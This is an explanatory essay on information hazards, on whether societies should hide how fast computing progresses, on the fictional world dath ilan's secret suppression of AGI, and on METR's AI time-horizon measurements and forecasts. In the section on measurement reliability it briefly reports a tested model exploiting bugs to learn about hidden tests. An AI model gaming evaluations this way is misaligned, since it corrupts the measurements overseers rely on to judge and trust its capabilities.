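# Information hazards and hiding the pace of technological progress to reduce existential risk

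## What an information hazard is

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), and people who study catastrophic risks from weapons, biology and artificial intelligence have used it since. Most of them have in mind instructions for making something dangerous, such as the design of a weapon. A stranger proposal is that a society might be safer if its members did not know how fast their technology, especially computing, was improving, because that knowledge alone could lead somebody to build something catastrophic too early. The fullest version of this proposal appears in fiction about a world called dath ilan, whose people have even hidden their own history. Physicists and AI developers have tried smaller parts of the proposal.

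Bostrom defines an information hazard as any risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." He leaves out false information because its potential for harm is obvious (a patient who wrongly believes that a drug is safe may die of it). He also leaves out commands. A dictator who orders an invasion transmits information and causes harm, but nobody would call the order an information hazard.

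The word "hazard" refers to a risk, whether or not harm follows. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology. Publishing it can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. When there is no specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers "potential information hazard", so that the unqualified term does not cover all biological research. The group also says it is a mistake to use the term only for knowledge that hurts the person who has it. A film spoiler does that, but the cases that worry people most harm others. In looser everyday usage, the term refers to the information itself instead of the risk, as in *Information Hazards*, a reference entry by Bloom and Alex_Altair with the same title as Bostrom's paper.

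Calling information a hazard does not imply that spreading it does more harm than good. Bostrom catalogues ways knowledge can cause harm and does not try to weigh them against its benefits. He points out that almost everyone accepts ignorance in particular situations, even though almost no one defends it in general. Courts keep certain information from jurors, and drug trials depend on patients not knowing who got the placebo.

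### How true information does harm

Bostrom first sorts information hazards by what is communicated. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be enough guidance for a well-prepared team to work out the rest. A demonstration that somebody has already succeeded is even more encouraging.

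An *attention hazard* can arise from material that is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has an enormous number of possible methods to choose from, and drawing attention to the promising ones shortens the search. If a country's defence debate centres on viral attack, its enemies may conclude that viruses deserve a closer look than conventional explosives. The better the defenders identify their worst vulnerability, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

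The other modes have less to do with technology. A *template hazard* is the risk of imitation, as when someone picks up the habits of a bad role model without noticing. A *signaling hazard* comes from what a message reveals about its sender. For example, some subjects attract cranks, and able researchers avoid them for fear of looking like cranks themselves. An *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented. A vivid account of an event can set off psychological reactions that a dry account would not.

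Bostrom's second classification sorts information hazards by their effects, which range from spoiled football matches to computer network failures. Only a few of its categories bear on the pace of technology. *Enemy hazard* is the risk that an adversary gains strength from what it learns. A country's own research can increase this risk, because spies steal designs and observers copy tactics, and the country may then face its own inventions in a war. For this reason, Bostrom thinks a country far ahead of its rivals may sometimes do better to slow down. *Competitiveness hazard* is the risk that a competitor gains an advantage from what it knows, even without ill will, as when a better-informed applicant gets the job.

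*Development hazard* is the broadest of the effects and the most important for the question of pace. Progress in a field gives people new capabilities, which can have bad consequences regardless of who is competing with whom. Bostrom's main example is physics before the Second World War, when researchers, many of whom had entered the field for the joy of discovery, laid the groundwork for nuclear weapons. He is willing to excuse their lack of foresight, but not the same carelessness in scientists who know what that research led to. Even innocent-looking work, such as medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality, carries some risk, in this case overpopulation, though that does not make the advances bad on balance.

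Bostrom concedes that the line between development hazards and adversarial ones is vague, and a single technology can be both. A weapon that strengthens a particular rival poses an enemy hazard, while a technology that is prone to severe accidents, or that almost anybody could abuse, poses a development hazard. The case for hiding the pace of progress rests mostly on development hazards, where the person who builds a dangerous technology too early need not be an enemy, or even reckless by ordinary standards.

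The most severe development hazards are existential risks. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* defines these as risks whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Bostrom did not count a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could recover, horrible as it would be. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay on the philosopher Toby Ord's similar definition, adds that this potential includes that of humanity's descendants as well as Homo sapiens. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what the term means, and asks among other things whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. Human extinction is the clearest case, and a permanent worldwide tyranny is the usual example of an existential catastrophe that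 people survive.

Drastic secrecy is worth discussing only because these stakes are so large. Bostrom argues that existential risks can deserve substantial concern even when they are very unlikely and very remote. Someone who accepts that will consider measures that would be absurd against ordinary dangers, though the argument doesn't show that any given measure would work.

### Method, possibility and pace

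A society that wants to hold off a dangerous technology could try to hide how to build it, that anyone can build it, or how fast the field is approaching it. Discussions of secrecy often treat these as the same, but in practice a society may hide one and still reveal another.

The fact that a technology is possible can be a valuable secret, though most people think of the method as the secret. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that the United States had worried about the wrong thing after 1945. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he argued that the one secret of the atomic bomb that might have been worth keeping was that such a bomb was possible, which the Americans had already revealed to everybody. He drew an analogy with codebreaking, where the most valuable thing to know about an intercepted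 message is that it is not gibberish. This is why armies mix meaningless strings of characters into their traffic. Similarly, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer."

Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. A team that does not know whether a goal is achievable must treat each failure as possible evidence that it isn't, and its sponsors will do the same. Once the team knows that somebody has succeeded, it can treat failure as a reason to try another approach. Wiener also claimed that, once the possibility was public, independent success would take only a few years anywhere in the world. That claim is much bolder, and whether it holds depends on money, materials and political will as well as knowledge.

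Knowing the pace of progress is different from knowing that a technology is possible or how to build it. People could always see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not whether the first aeroplane was five years away or five hundred. People can also know a method while knowing little about the state of their field. Wiener describes an integral equation he had helped to solve, which came up during the war in his own project and in at least two unrelated ones. Secrecy kept the projects apart, so each had to make the discovery independently. He estimated the resulting delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more.

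Current AI offers a simple example of publishing the pace of progress without the methods behind it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a human expert would need. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts the horizon at a 50% success rate, using results on more than a hundred software tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in the original dataset, from March 2025, the horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

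A reader who knows only that much can already make a forecast. Five doublings take 35 months and multiply the horizon by 32, so if a system manages one-hour tasks half the time, a successor 35 months later would manage 32-hour tasks half the time. The forecast may be wrong, as METR warns that the margins of error are wide and that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, but an investor or a defence ministry could still act on it. Yet the reader has learned nothing about the network design, training data or code needed to build any of these systems.

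Pace is easier to separate from method than from possibility. A published growth curve need not reveal a method, but it does show that every level of performance it has already reached is possible. It also gives evidence about higher levels, and the strength of that evidence depends on how long the trend has held. A company can therefore guard its methods for years while advertising its pace every month, but a government that wanted to hide the possibility of some machine would also have to hide much about pace.

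Bostrom's 2011 typology has no category for information about the pace of progress. The closest fit is probably attention hazard, because evidence of rapid progress draws money and talent to a field whose results may already be public. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treated the matter separately. It distinguished openness about science and source code from openness about capabilities, meaning what machines can do at a given time and when developers expect further advances. Bostrom argued that governments and citizens who want to prepare need only the information about capabilities, not the technical detail. He thought releasing it would help societies oversee AI and adapt to it, but in some models it could also worsen a race between developers.

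### The range of responses

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. Information may do so much more good than harm that even a society that fully accounted for every hazard would gather and share too little of it. He also thinks ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. People can tolerate some hazards and insure against others.

When a hazard does call for action, the action can be mild. One option is to invest less in discovering or spreading some kinds of information, as someone who dislikes spoilers might stop reading reviews. Another is to release *more* information, because sometimes the danger comes from knowing only part of it. A policy change can also remove the harm without restricting the information. Suppose genetic tests let buyers of private health insurance learn their own risks, but insurers don't learn them. The people at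 highest risk would buy the most cover, premiums would rise, healthier people would drop out, and in an extreme case the market would collapse. Publicly funded care for everyone avoids this. For other hazards, it may be enough to choose the format and context carefully. Bostrom puts active suppression, through bans, censorship, disinformation, encryption or secrecy, at the far end of the range.

Where a policy of hiding pace falls on this range depends on when it starts. People had to choose tasks, time human experts and plot the results to produce METR's trend line. If they hadn't, there would be no line to suppress, although people close to the field would still have formed impressions of its speed. Now that the chart is public, most of the mild options are no longer available.

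Bostrom puts policy analysis outside the scope of his paper and ends by sketching two opposed attitudes, without saying which is right for science as a whole. Someone with the first attitude would give up the unqualified commitment to truth-seeking and ask which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or impede. Outsiders would take part in that discussion because scholars favour their own subjects. Someone with the second would grant that knowledge is sometimes harmful but still defend free inquiry as likely to be better overall. Bostrom includes some good arguments for the second attitude, among them the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's complaint that secrecy serves insiders and the worry that convenient exceptions weaken norms of honesty.

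### Withholding, censorship and deception

Bostrom groups quite different measures under suppression, and a slight extension of one of his examples shows how they differ. A mother is dying while her only son fights in a distant war. The son is killed, and a letter with the news is on its way. If it arrives after her death, she dies in peace. Now suppose a nurse receives the letter and keeps it in a drawer. She *withholds* true information. If she also forbids the other visitors to mention the death, she *censors* them, because she uses her authority to stop them from saying what they would otherwise have said. If she tells the mother that the son is well, she *deceives* her.

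Withholding information is the mildest of these acts, but it still has drawbacks. As Bostrom observes, the mother may need the news to change her will, and such concealment may erode trust among people who learn of it. Some philosophers would add that not knowing the things that matter most to you makes your life worse, even if it is pleasant.

Censorship is difficult in practice because an attempt to silence someone who wants to speak is itself news. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

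A deception works only if everyone who knows the truth cooperates. When Stalin's wife Nadezhda Alliluyeva died in 1932, apparently by suicide, the Soviet authorities gave the cause as appendicitis. Those who had found the body were then in grave danger, and a later trial, allegedly on unrelated matters, ended in the execution of two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate. Stalin's regime was extreme, and most official lies do less harm. But when authorities lie about a fact that many people can check, they have to deal with the people who have checked it.

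Withholding information can also lead to the more serious act of lying about it. If an official refuses to tell a reporter how fast computer chips are improving, the refusal is itself a clue. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. A false figure gives no such clue as long as people believe it. An authority that starts by keeping quiet about the pace of progress will therefore repeatedly face situations in which a lie would protect the secret better than silence.

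## Dath ilan: a fictional society that hides its own history

Dath ilan is a fictional parallel Earth whose government conceals dangerous technologies from its own people, staging deceptions when silence would not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who thinks humanity will probably fail to make advanced AI safe, invented it by imagining a world in which he was the median person. *Dath Ilan*, a reference entry by Yudkowsky and Ravid, describes a society with technology about as advanced as Earth's, or slightly less, but much better coordination, meaning that people can agree on a policy and keep to it even when each could gain by breaking it.

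Yudkowsky calls most of what he writes "rational fiction", in which events are supposed to unfold as they really would, given the premise. Some readers who worry about AI have therefore debated the dath ilan stories as a rough policy sketch.

### How the setting changed

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan in a 2014 Tumblr post, "My April Fools' Day Confession". This earliest version has no hidden history. The narrator claims to be an average man from dath ilan who found himself in Yudkowsky's body. Only after reaching Earth does he work out that dath ilan must have had a secret policy, which nobody there had ever told him about. Nobody in dath ilan discussed nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence, and in retrospect he finds this suspicious because the "serious people" in charge surely had enough imagination to think of them. Computing had also stalled about ten years before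 he left. Having seen Earth, he is fairly sure that dath ilan could have built faster chips if the serious people had thought it wise.

The narrator reached that conclusion only by comparing dath ilan with a second planet, since a person who has seen only one rate of progress has little reason to call it slow. The other obvious comparison is with the past. In the 2014 version, people still had access to their history, and anyone old enough could have remembered when computers were improving faster.

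Yudkowsky played the character again on a later April Fools' Day and answered questions from the public. Asked about his world's biggest problem, he guessed that its leaders were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He again relied on indirect evidence: nobody talked about AGI, computing had progressed slowly compared with Earth, and his ordinary schooling had prepared him remarkably well for the subject.

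The hidden history first appeared in glowfic, collaborative fiction in which authors take turns writing for their characters. According to Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*, a fan reference page, the society screened off its history at great expense and for secret reasons, a detail absent from the posts outside glowfic. Yudkowsky and Ravid write that dath ilan hid all its old books and mothballed all its old cities. The aim was to cut every causal path by which the past could inform or influence anyone now living, except the few who keep the secret.

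Readers often assume that the purpose was to conceal AI, or how fast computing had advanced. Hints in the stories support this, but the characters are unsure. Keltham, the dath ilani hero of the glowfic *planecrash*, does not know why his world gave up its past. After landing in a world with real gods, he wonders whether dath ilan once had gods too and hid them so that nobody could pray to them. The missing history also has a storytelling purpose, separate from whether hiding it would be good policy. Yudkowsky and Ravid note that dath ilani characters who know no history arrive in badly run worlds with little idea of what such places are like, and have to learn from experience.

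### The closed assembly

One glowfic passage describes how the policy of secrecy began, a few generations before the main stories. The Keepers are a group who train much more rigorously in rationality than other citizens, look after dangerous knowledge, and act as a counterweight to Governance, the single world government. The highest Keeper first called the nine Legislators to a secret meeting. Soon afterwards, she and the Legislators called an emergency closed assembly of the 324 Representatives.

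She told the Representatives that the universe had turned out to be more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization (as the dath ilani call their society) had to shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving. She asked them to slow or halt several major technologies, which would take far more electronic surveillance to enforce than anyone had considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's smart people, including those not yet born, would seem to the public to burn out or retire, but would actually join a secret project and work under maximum security.

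She did not tell the 324 Representatives why, because Civilization had not yet built any means of stopping the information from spreading, and each additional listener would add to the risk. The Representatives therefore had to approve the secrecy measures before they could learn the reason for them. Most of the programme withholds information, but the sham retirements are deception on an enormous scale, since the colleagues and relatives of each scientist who disappears must believe that the scientist burned out.

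An unexplained demand of this size needs some guarantee of sincerity. As readers recount the scene, the highest Keeper then provides one by destroying her own brain, the only way to die permanently in a world that preserves its dead in the hope of reviving them. According to the narration, a sane system should ignore such a gesture, because rewarding it would select for leaders willing to kill themselves. The Representatives nevertheless take her proposal more seriously and adopt it. One reader complained that this contradicts the decision theory every dath ilani child learns. Another suggested that her death changed the Representatives' view of how bad things were, because they were confident a Keeper would not do this frivolously. Yudkowsky evidently thought that ordinary testimony would not have been enough, even from the most trusted person in the most trusting society he could imagine.

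Dath ilani also consult the Keepers first about other weapons. Yudkowsky and Ravid mention a dath ilani counterpart of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction on Earth. She told Governance about her idea for nuclear weapons only after talking to the Keepers.

### Steering people who do not know why

Because of this secrecy, most citizens have never heard of AGI, but they still propose things that would bring it closer. The Keepers have to stop those proposals without explaining why.

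They do much of this through prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet is an estimate of the event's probability. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if voters later judge a policy to have been a mistake. It trades at 20 cents, so traders put the chance of regret at about 20%. The Keepers, who know something the other traders don't, buy until the price reaches 80 cents. Everyone can now see that voters will probably regret the policy, and its supporters drop it, though nobody has published a reason.

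One dath ilani character describes a proposal to push harder to teach average children "computer-science" once the next generation was slightly smarter. The Keepers bid against it, and the only harm specified in the market was that people would later vote that it had been a bad idea. The character supposes that the subject must warp some people's thinking in a way the Keepers would rather not describe. If the Keepers were really worried about AI, his explanation protects their secret better than silence would, because it satisfies his curiosity. He also says that what the Keepers bid against "largely doesn't get done", and admits that corrupt Keepers could use the same method to steer Civilization wherever they liked. The method works only while people trust the Keepers, and a conspicuous bid may itself be a clue.

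Dath ilani schools teach children much of the theory behind AI safety without telling them what it is for. Children learn the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine may not be kind. They also learn about Goodhart's Curse, which is that searching hard for whatever scores best on an imperfect measure of value tends to find cases where the measure overstates the value. Teachers present such ideas through hypothetical aliens and malfunctioning economies. The narrator of the 2014 post also remembers a surprising amount of publicity about agents that can modify themselves. He concludes that the leaders wanted as many people as possible to look for mistakes in the theory their secret AI developers were using.

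This is the cleverest part of the scheme because it recovers some of the outside criticism that secret research usually loses. But it also makes the secret harder to keep. Yudkowsky's narrator made many correct inferences about AGI as soon as somebody on Earth mentioned it. A population with the same education would need only one such hint, and Governance would have to keep anyone from giving it for generations.

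### "Dark ilan" and the danger of knowing the pace

Yudkowsky's own stories mostly leave readers to infer the connection between hidden history and fast computers. Ozy Brennan's *dark ilan*, a comic piece of fan fiction, makes it explicit. In the story, dath ilan recruits and isolates people who discover that AGI is possible and that the authorities are hiding it. Vellam, a former cheese inspector of average intelligence and obsessive curiosity, works this out on his own and tells no one for two years. He then reports it and moves to the secret AI laboratory, where about one in ten residents had made the same discovery.

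Vellam tells a Keeper that the official reason for hiding history doesn't make sense. Dath ilan openly uses machine learning in self-driving cars, computer vision and automated trading. These uses show far more clearly than any ancient record could that a thinking machine is possible, and people keep drawing that conclusion.

The Keeper answers that the main information hazard is "how quickly computer technology is supposed to progress", rather than the possibility of thinking machines. Ordinary dath ilani believe that computers improve slowly or not at all, and they would learn otherwise from history. The setting is comic, but the argument has some merit. It is hard to hide that a technology is possible once people use weaker versions of it every day. But someone who believes that a thinking machine is possible but a thousand years away has little reason to start building one. Hiding the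 pace of progress could therefore protect a society even after it has failed to hide that thinking machines are possible.

Vellam objects that concealing rapid progress in computers might require hiding a century or two before their invention, but would hardly require hiding human evolution. He also reports other oddities, including a triangle of the Pacific that every shipping route avoids and large parts of the Arctic that nobody may settle. The Keeper gives in and admits that the universe is full of superintelligences that do not share human values. People in the past used rites to attract their attention and made bargains with them. Dath ilan hid its history because it could think of no other way to hide the evidence that these superintelligences exist. She adds that AGI is the *small* secret. It is safe enough for most people to learn, so the Keepers use it as a test of character. By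 the end, Vellam has also learned that cats are sapient and that he will be studying magic.

So the clearest statement of the pace hazard in this body of fiction is a cover story, though it may still be true, even within the plot. Brennan's Keepers swear never to lie, but they may mislead people with accurate statements. If this Keeper kept her oath, pace really is the main hazard with AI, and she misled Vellam by letting him think that it explained the missing history. Even so, the twist illustrates a weakness of any policy whose reasons are secret. Vellam had accepted one explanation from the authorities and then discovered another, and a citizen in his position could never be sure that they weren't hiding a further one.

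### The 97% forecast

The stories give only one number that bears on how well dath ilan's strategy might work, and readers have disputed it at length. Dath ilan practises cryonics, the preservation of the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Only about a hundred people a year miss out and "die for real". Prediction markets in which Keepers may trade put the chance that the preserved will be revived at 97%. The character who reports this stresses that the figure already accounts for everything that could go wrong before then, including the collapse of Civilization.

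A reader who had collected the passages about AI inferred that dath ilan must have at least a 97% chance of solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers would want it to have. The reader reasoned that an unaligned AGI would kill everyone, including people who are cryonically frozen, so a world that revives them must have avoided one. The reader also reported that Yudkowsky privately confirmed the conclusion.

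Critics replied that a careful civilization could avoid building an unaligned AGI without ever building an aligned one. It might never build AGI at all and revive its dead by other means. The probability of solving alignment must therefore be at least 97% minus the probability of reviving people *without* solving it. The inference holds if the second probability is zero, but if half of all successful revivals would happen without aligned AGI, the lower limit drops to 48.5%. One critic thought such revivals might make up nearly the whole 97%. Another participant answered that the human brain is so complex that nobody could be that confident of revival without counting on very strong AI. That would make the inference hold, but only by adding a premise about medicine that the quoted passage doesn't contain.

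Commenters also disputed whose forecast the 97% was. Most dath ilani have never heard of AGI, so they cannot have factored it into their bets. One commenter objected that if the Keepers set the price by outbidding everyone, the figure is a press statement from the Keepers and no longer a market forecast. Defenders suggested that ordinary traders might sensibly refuse to bet against people who know more, or that the Keepers might run their own market, but neither suggestion gives an outsider a way to check the number.

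Some readers found 97% absurdly high for something so far off. A thousand separate threats averaging a 0.003% chance each would use up the 3% allowed for failure, and the sceptics could name several, such as a political faction that wanted to make permanent death a punishment. Others thought the sceptics were underrating a competent civilization. One participant put the danger from supervolcanoes at about one in a thousand per millennium, which would use up little of the 3%.

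Yudkowsky's reported confirmation settles what he intended. As a critic pointed out, it doesn't justify the inference from the text, because an author's private claim about his world adds to what his character said. Even if every reader had accepted the number, it would have no bearing on real policy, because Yudkowsky chose it for a fictional world.

### What a story can show

A novelist can make any plan succeed, so the success of secrecy in dath ilan is no evidence that secrecy works. One reader of the compilation pointed out that once you know an idea from fiction is worth considering, learning that it succeeded in the story gives you almost no more information. Others recalled Yudkowsky's own warning against generalising from fictional evidence. A vivid story also tends to become the starting point for people's estimates, even when they know it is made up.

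A more modest defence of fiction is that describing a complicated plan in detail forces an author to say who does what and in what order, so a reader can look for the step that would fail. The passage about the closed assembly holds up quite well by this standard. It identifies a real difficulty, that officials cannot safely explain a secret until they have a way to contain it, and it includes the surveillance that a story about a gentler utopia would have left out. Elsewhere the stories are much vaguer. When the public asked how dath ilan had solved some problem, Yudkowsky often answered that its people were good at economics or coordination, so the problem never arose. Several readers found this frustrating because they wanted to know how to become good at coordination.

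Dath ilan hides AGI, slows computing, and puts a fifth of its best minds to work on safety for generations. If it survives, any of these could be the reason, and a real test would have to separate them. The reader who compiled the passages suspected that coordination mattered more than raw ability, though the stories can't confirm it. Another reader doubted that "all the cloak and dagger stuff" was the best approach, and a dath ilan that did the same research openly might fare equally well.

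### What dath ilan has that Earth lacks

The plan depends most heavily on having one world government. A firm that makes faster computers than its competitors will normally take their customers. One reader objected that Civilization could stop this only by getting every manufacturer to hold back, which would hardly be subtle. Another replied that in a culture where intellectuals understood why some subjects should stay out of public discussion, even the fringes would stay silent. That might explain the silence about AGI, but not why manufacturers hold back, since they can build faster chips without discussing AGI. Governance needs its controls and surveillance to stop them, with no foreign state beyond their reach.

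Dath ilan's people are also much more intelligent than Earth's. Yudkowsky and Ravid give their average IQ as 143 on Earth's scale, a score that about one person in 500 reaches on Earth. This follows generations of government subsidies for what the dath ilani call "heritage optimization". There are only a billion dath ilani, and all of them were trained in rationality at school. Some readers were disappointed to learn this because they had hoped dath ilan was an Earth where things had gone just a little better. One compared it to Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which the recipe for a perfect revolution requires living on the Moon and finding a sentient computer.

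Intelligence alone might not help much. One reader imagined making everybody involved in approving new medicines much cleverer. The regulators would catch more errors, but the drug companies would get better at disguising them, and patients might be no better off. Dath ilan also needs enough trust that legislators will reorganise the world on a Keeper's word and investors will abandon a project because of an unexplained bid. The stories take this trust as given and show Keepers who deserve it. That greatly helps the plan, but no real government can assume it deserves the same trust.

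Finally, dath ilan's leaders acted early, generations before the main stories, so the controls were long established by the time computers could drive cars. Outside the fiction, Yudkowsky did not think Earth could catch up. In his interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined having the power to make laws. His first thought was a well-paid research project on an island, where people could work on AGI without their publications bringing disaster closer. But without magical powers or "an utterly unshakeable regime", he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet where computers were already everywhere. He saw roughly zero hope of even the island project happening in real life.

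## What people infer and do when they know how fast computing improves

The Keeper in Brennan's story tells Vellam that the danger lies in knowing how quickly computers improve. She also says that Civilization can't risk somebody starting an independent project to research existential risks, but she doesn't explain how knowing the pace would lead to one. Presumably people would first use the rate of past progress to forecast when computers would reach some ability they cared about. If the date were close, investors might put in money, governments might start programmes and researchers might change fields. Any of these steps can fail, so hiding the pace of progress is worthwhile only if knowing it would lead people to act often enough to matter.

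### From a rate to a date

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, at 320 minutes. Someone who knows only this number can't tell when AI systems will manage tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Those tasks are 31 times longer, and closing that gap might take a year or a century.

Someone who has the whole series can do better. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, then

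$$\text{wait} = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Reaching month-long tasks would take just under five doublings. METR gives three doubling times, depending on the year the trend starts, and each leads to a different date.

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Wait for month-long tasks | Date, counting from Opus 4.5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |
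| 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The waits and dates are simple arithmetic, not METR's forecasts, but they show why knowing the pace helps a forecaster more than knowing the current level. The date depends on the logarithm of the horizon, which reduces the effect of any error in the horizon. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, yet at the fastest rate the two ends give dates only about six months apart. Choosing the 2019 trend over the 2024 one moves the date by almost eighteen months. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, concludes that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve more than its latest point.

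Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used the trend to make a forecast in January 2026. The long-run rate implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. Five weeks later, METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software felt much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she had apparently underestimated the pace despite having some of the best public data on it.

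### Whether the rate is real

METR cannot observe a time horizon directly. It gives a model many tasks, records which ones the model completes, and fits a curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time *t*, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. So *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

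This method can produce odd results. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) considered what would happen if all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes were changed to successes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12, because the fitted curve is steeper without the failures on easy tasks. METR also explained that on 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, a penalty that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering the 320 minutes above by 20% would delay the date for month-long tasks by one or two months.

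The choice of tasks matters more. In early 2026 METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a month-long task was over five times longer than any of them. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the other times. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

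The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the human times are all wrong by the same proportion, the doubling time stays the same. It would change if the error grew with task difficulty, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's harder tasks had gone to stronger human testers.

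Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated from data how AI difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models METR measured crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of 60 minutes. If Fithian is right, some of the acceleration since 2024 may come from how time horizons are measured rather than from the models. *How to game the METR plot* also raises the suspicion that the logistic fit, together with METR's habit of adding models it expects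 to advance the frontier, almost guarantees a straight line.

METR responded by getting harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, also warned that the capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities still improved exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of them useful. The exponential trend is therefore probably real for work that a computer can check, which is only part of AI research.

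### Why a good rate can give a bad date

A trend line reflects the inputs to a field over the period it covers. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration by the following October to help from AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If AI is speeding up its own development, the curve may steepen, but if higher spending is the cause, the curve should flatten when investors are no longer willing to pay for it.

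The forecaster also has to choose the right target. A month-long software task is easy to define, but people fear what a system capable of such tasks might do in the world, and horizons outside software can be far shorter. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

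Naam thinks even software benchmarks mislead. Using data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own research work, he calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Such a gap alone wouldn't mean a long delay, as even a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, or about 19 months at METR's fastest rate. Naam's stronger claim is that the real horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled, from 23% in March to 46% in October.

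### Thirty years of dates for thinking machines

People were extrapolating from computing power to AI long before anybody measured time horizons. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needed about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. The brain is roughly 100,000 times bigger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Given how quickly computers were improving, he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

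Bostrom used similar reasoning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue that superhuman AI might well arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. That thousandfold range is about ten doublings, or 15 years if chips double in power every 18 months. The supercomputer Summit passed the upper figure in 2018 but showed no sign of intelligence, because it had no program that could think. Both writers knew that fast hardware wasn't enough, and expected the software to follow. Highly capable AI did appear in the 2020s, but it came from training enormous neural networks on text, which neither paper had described.

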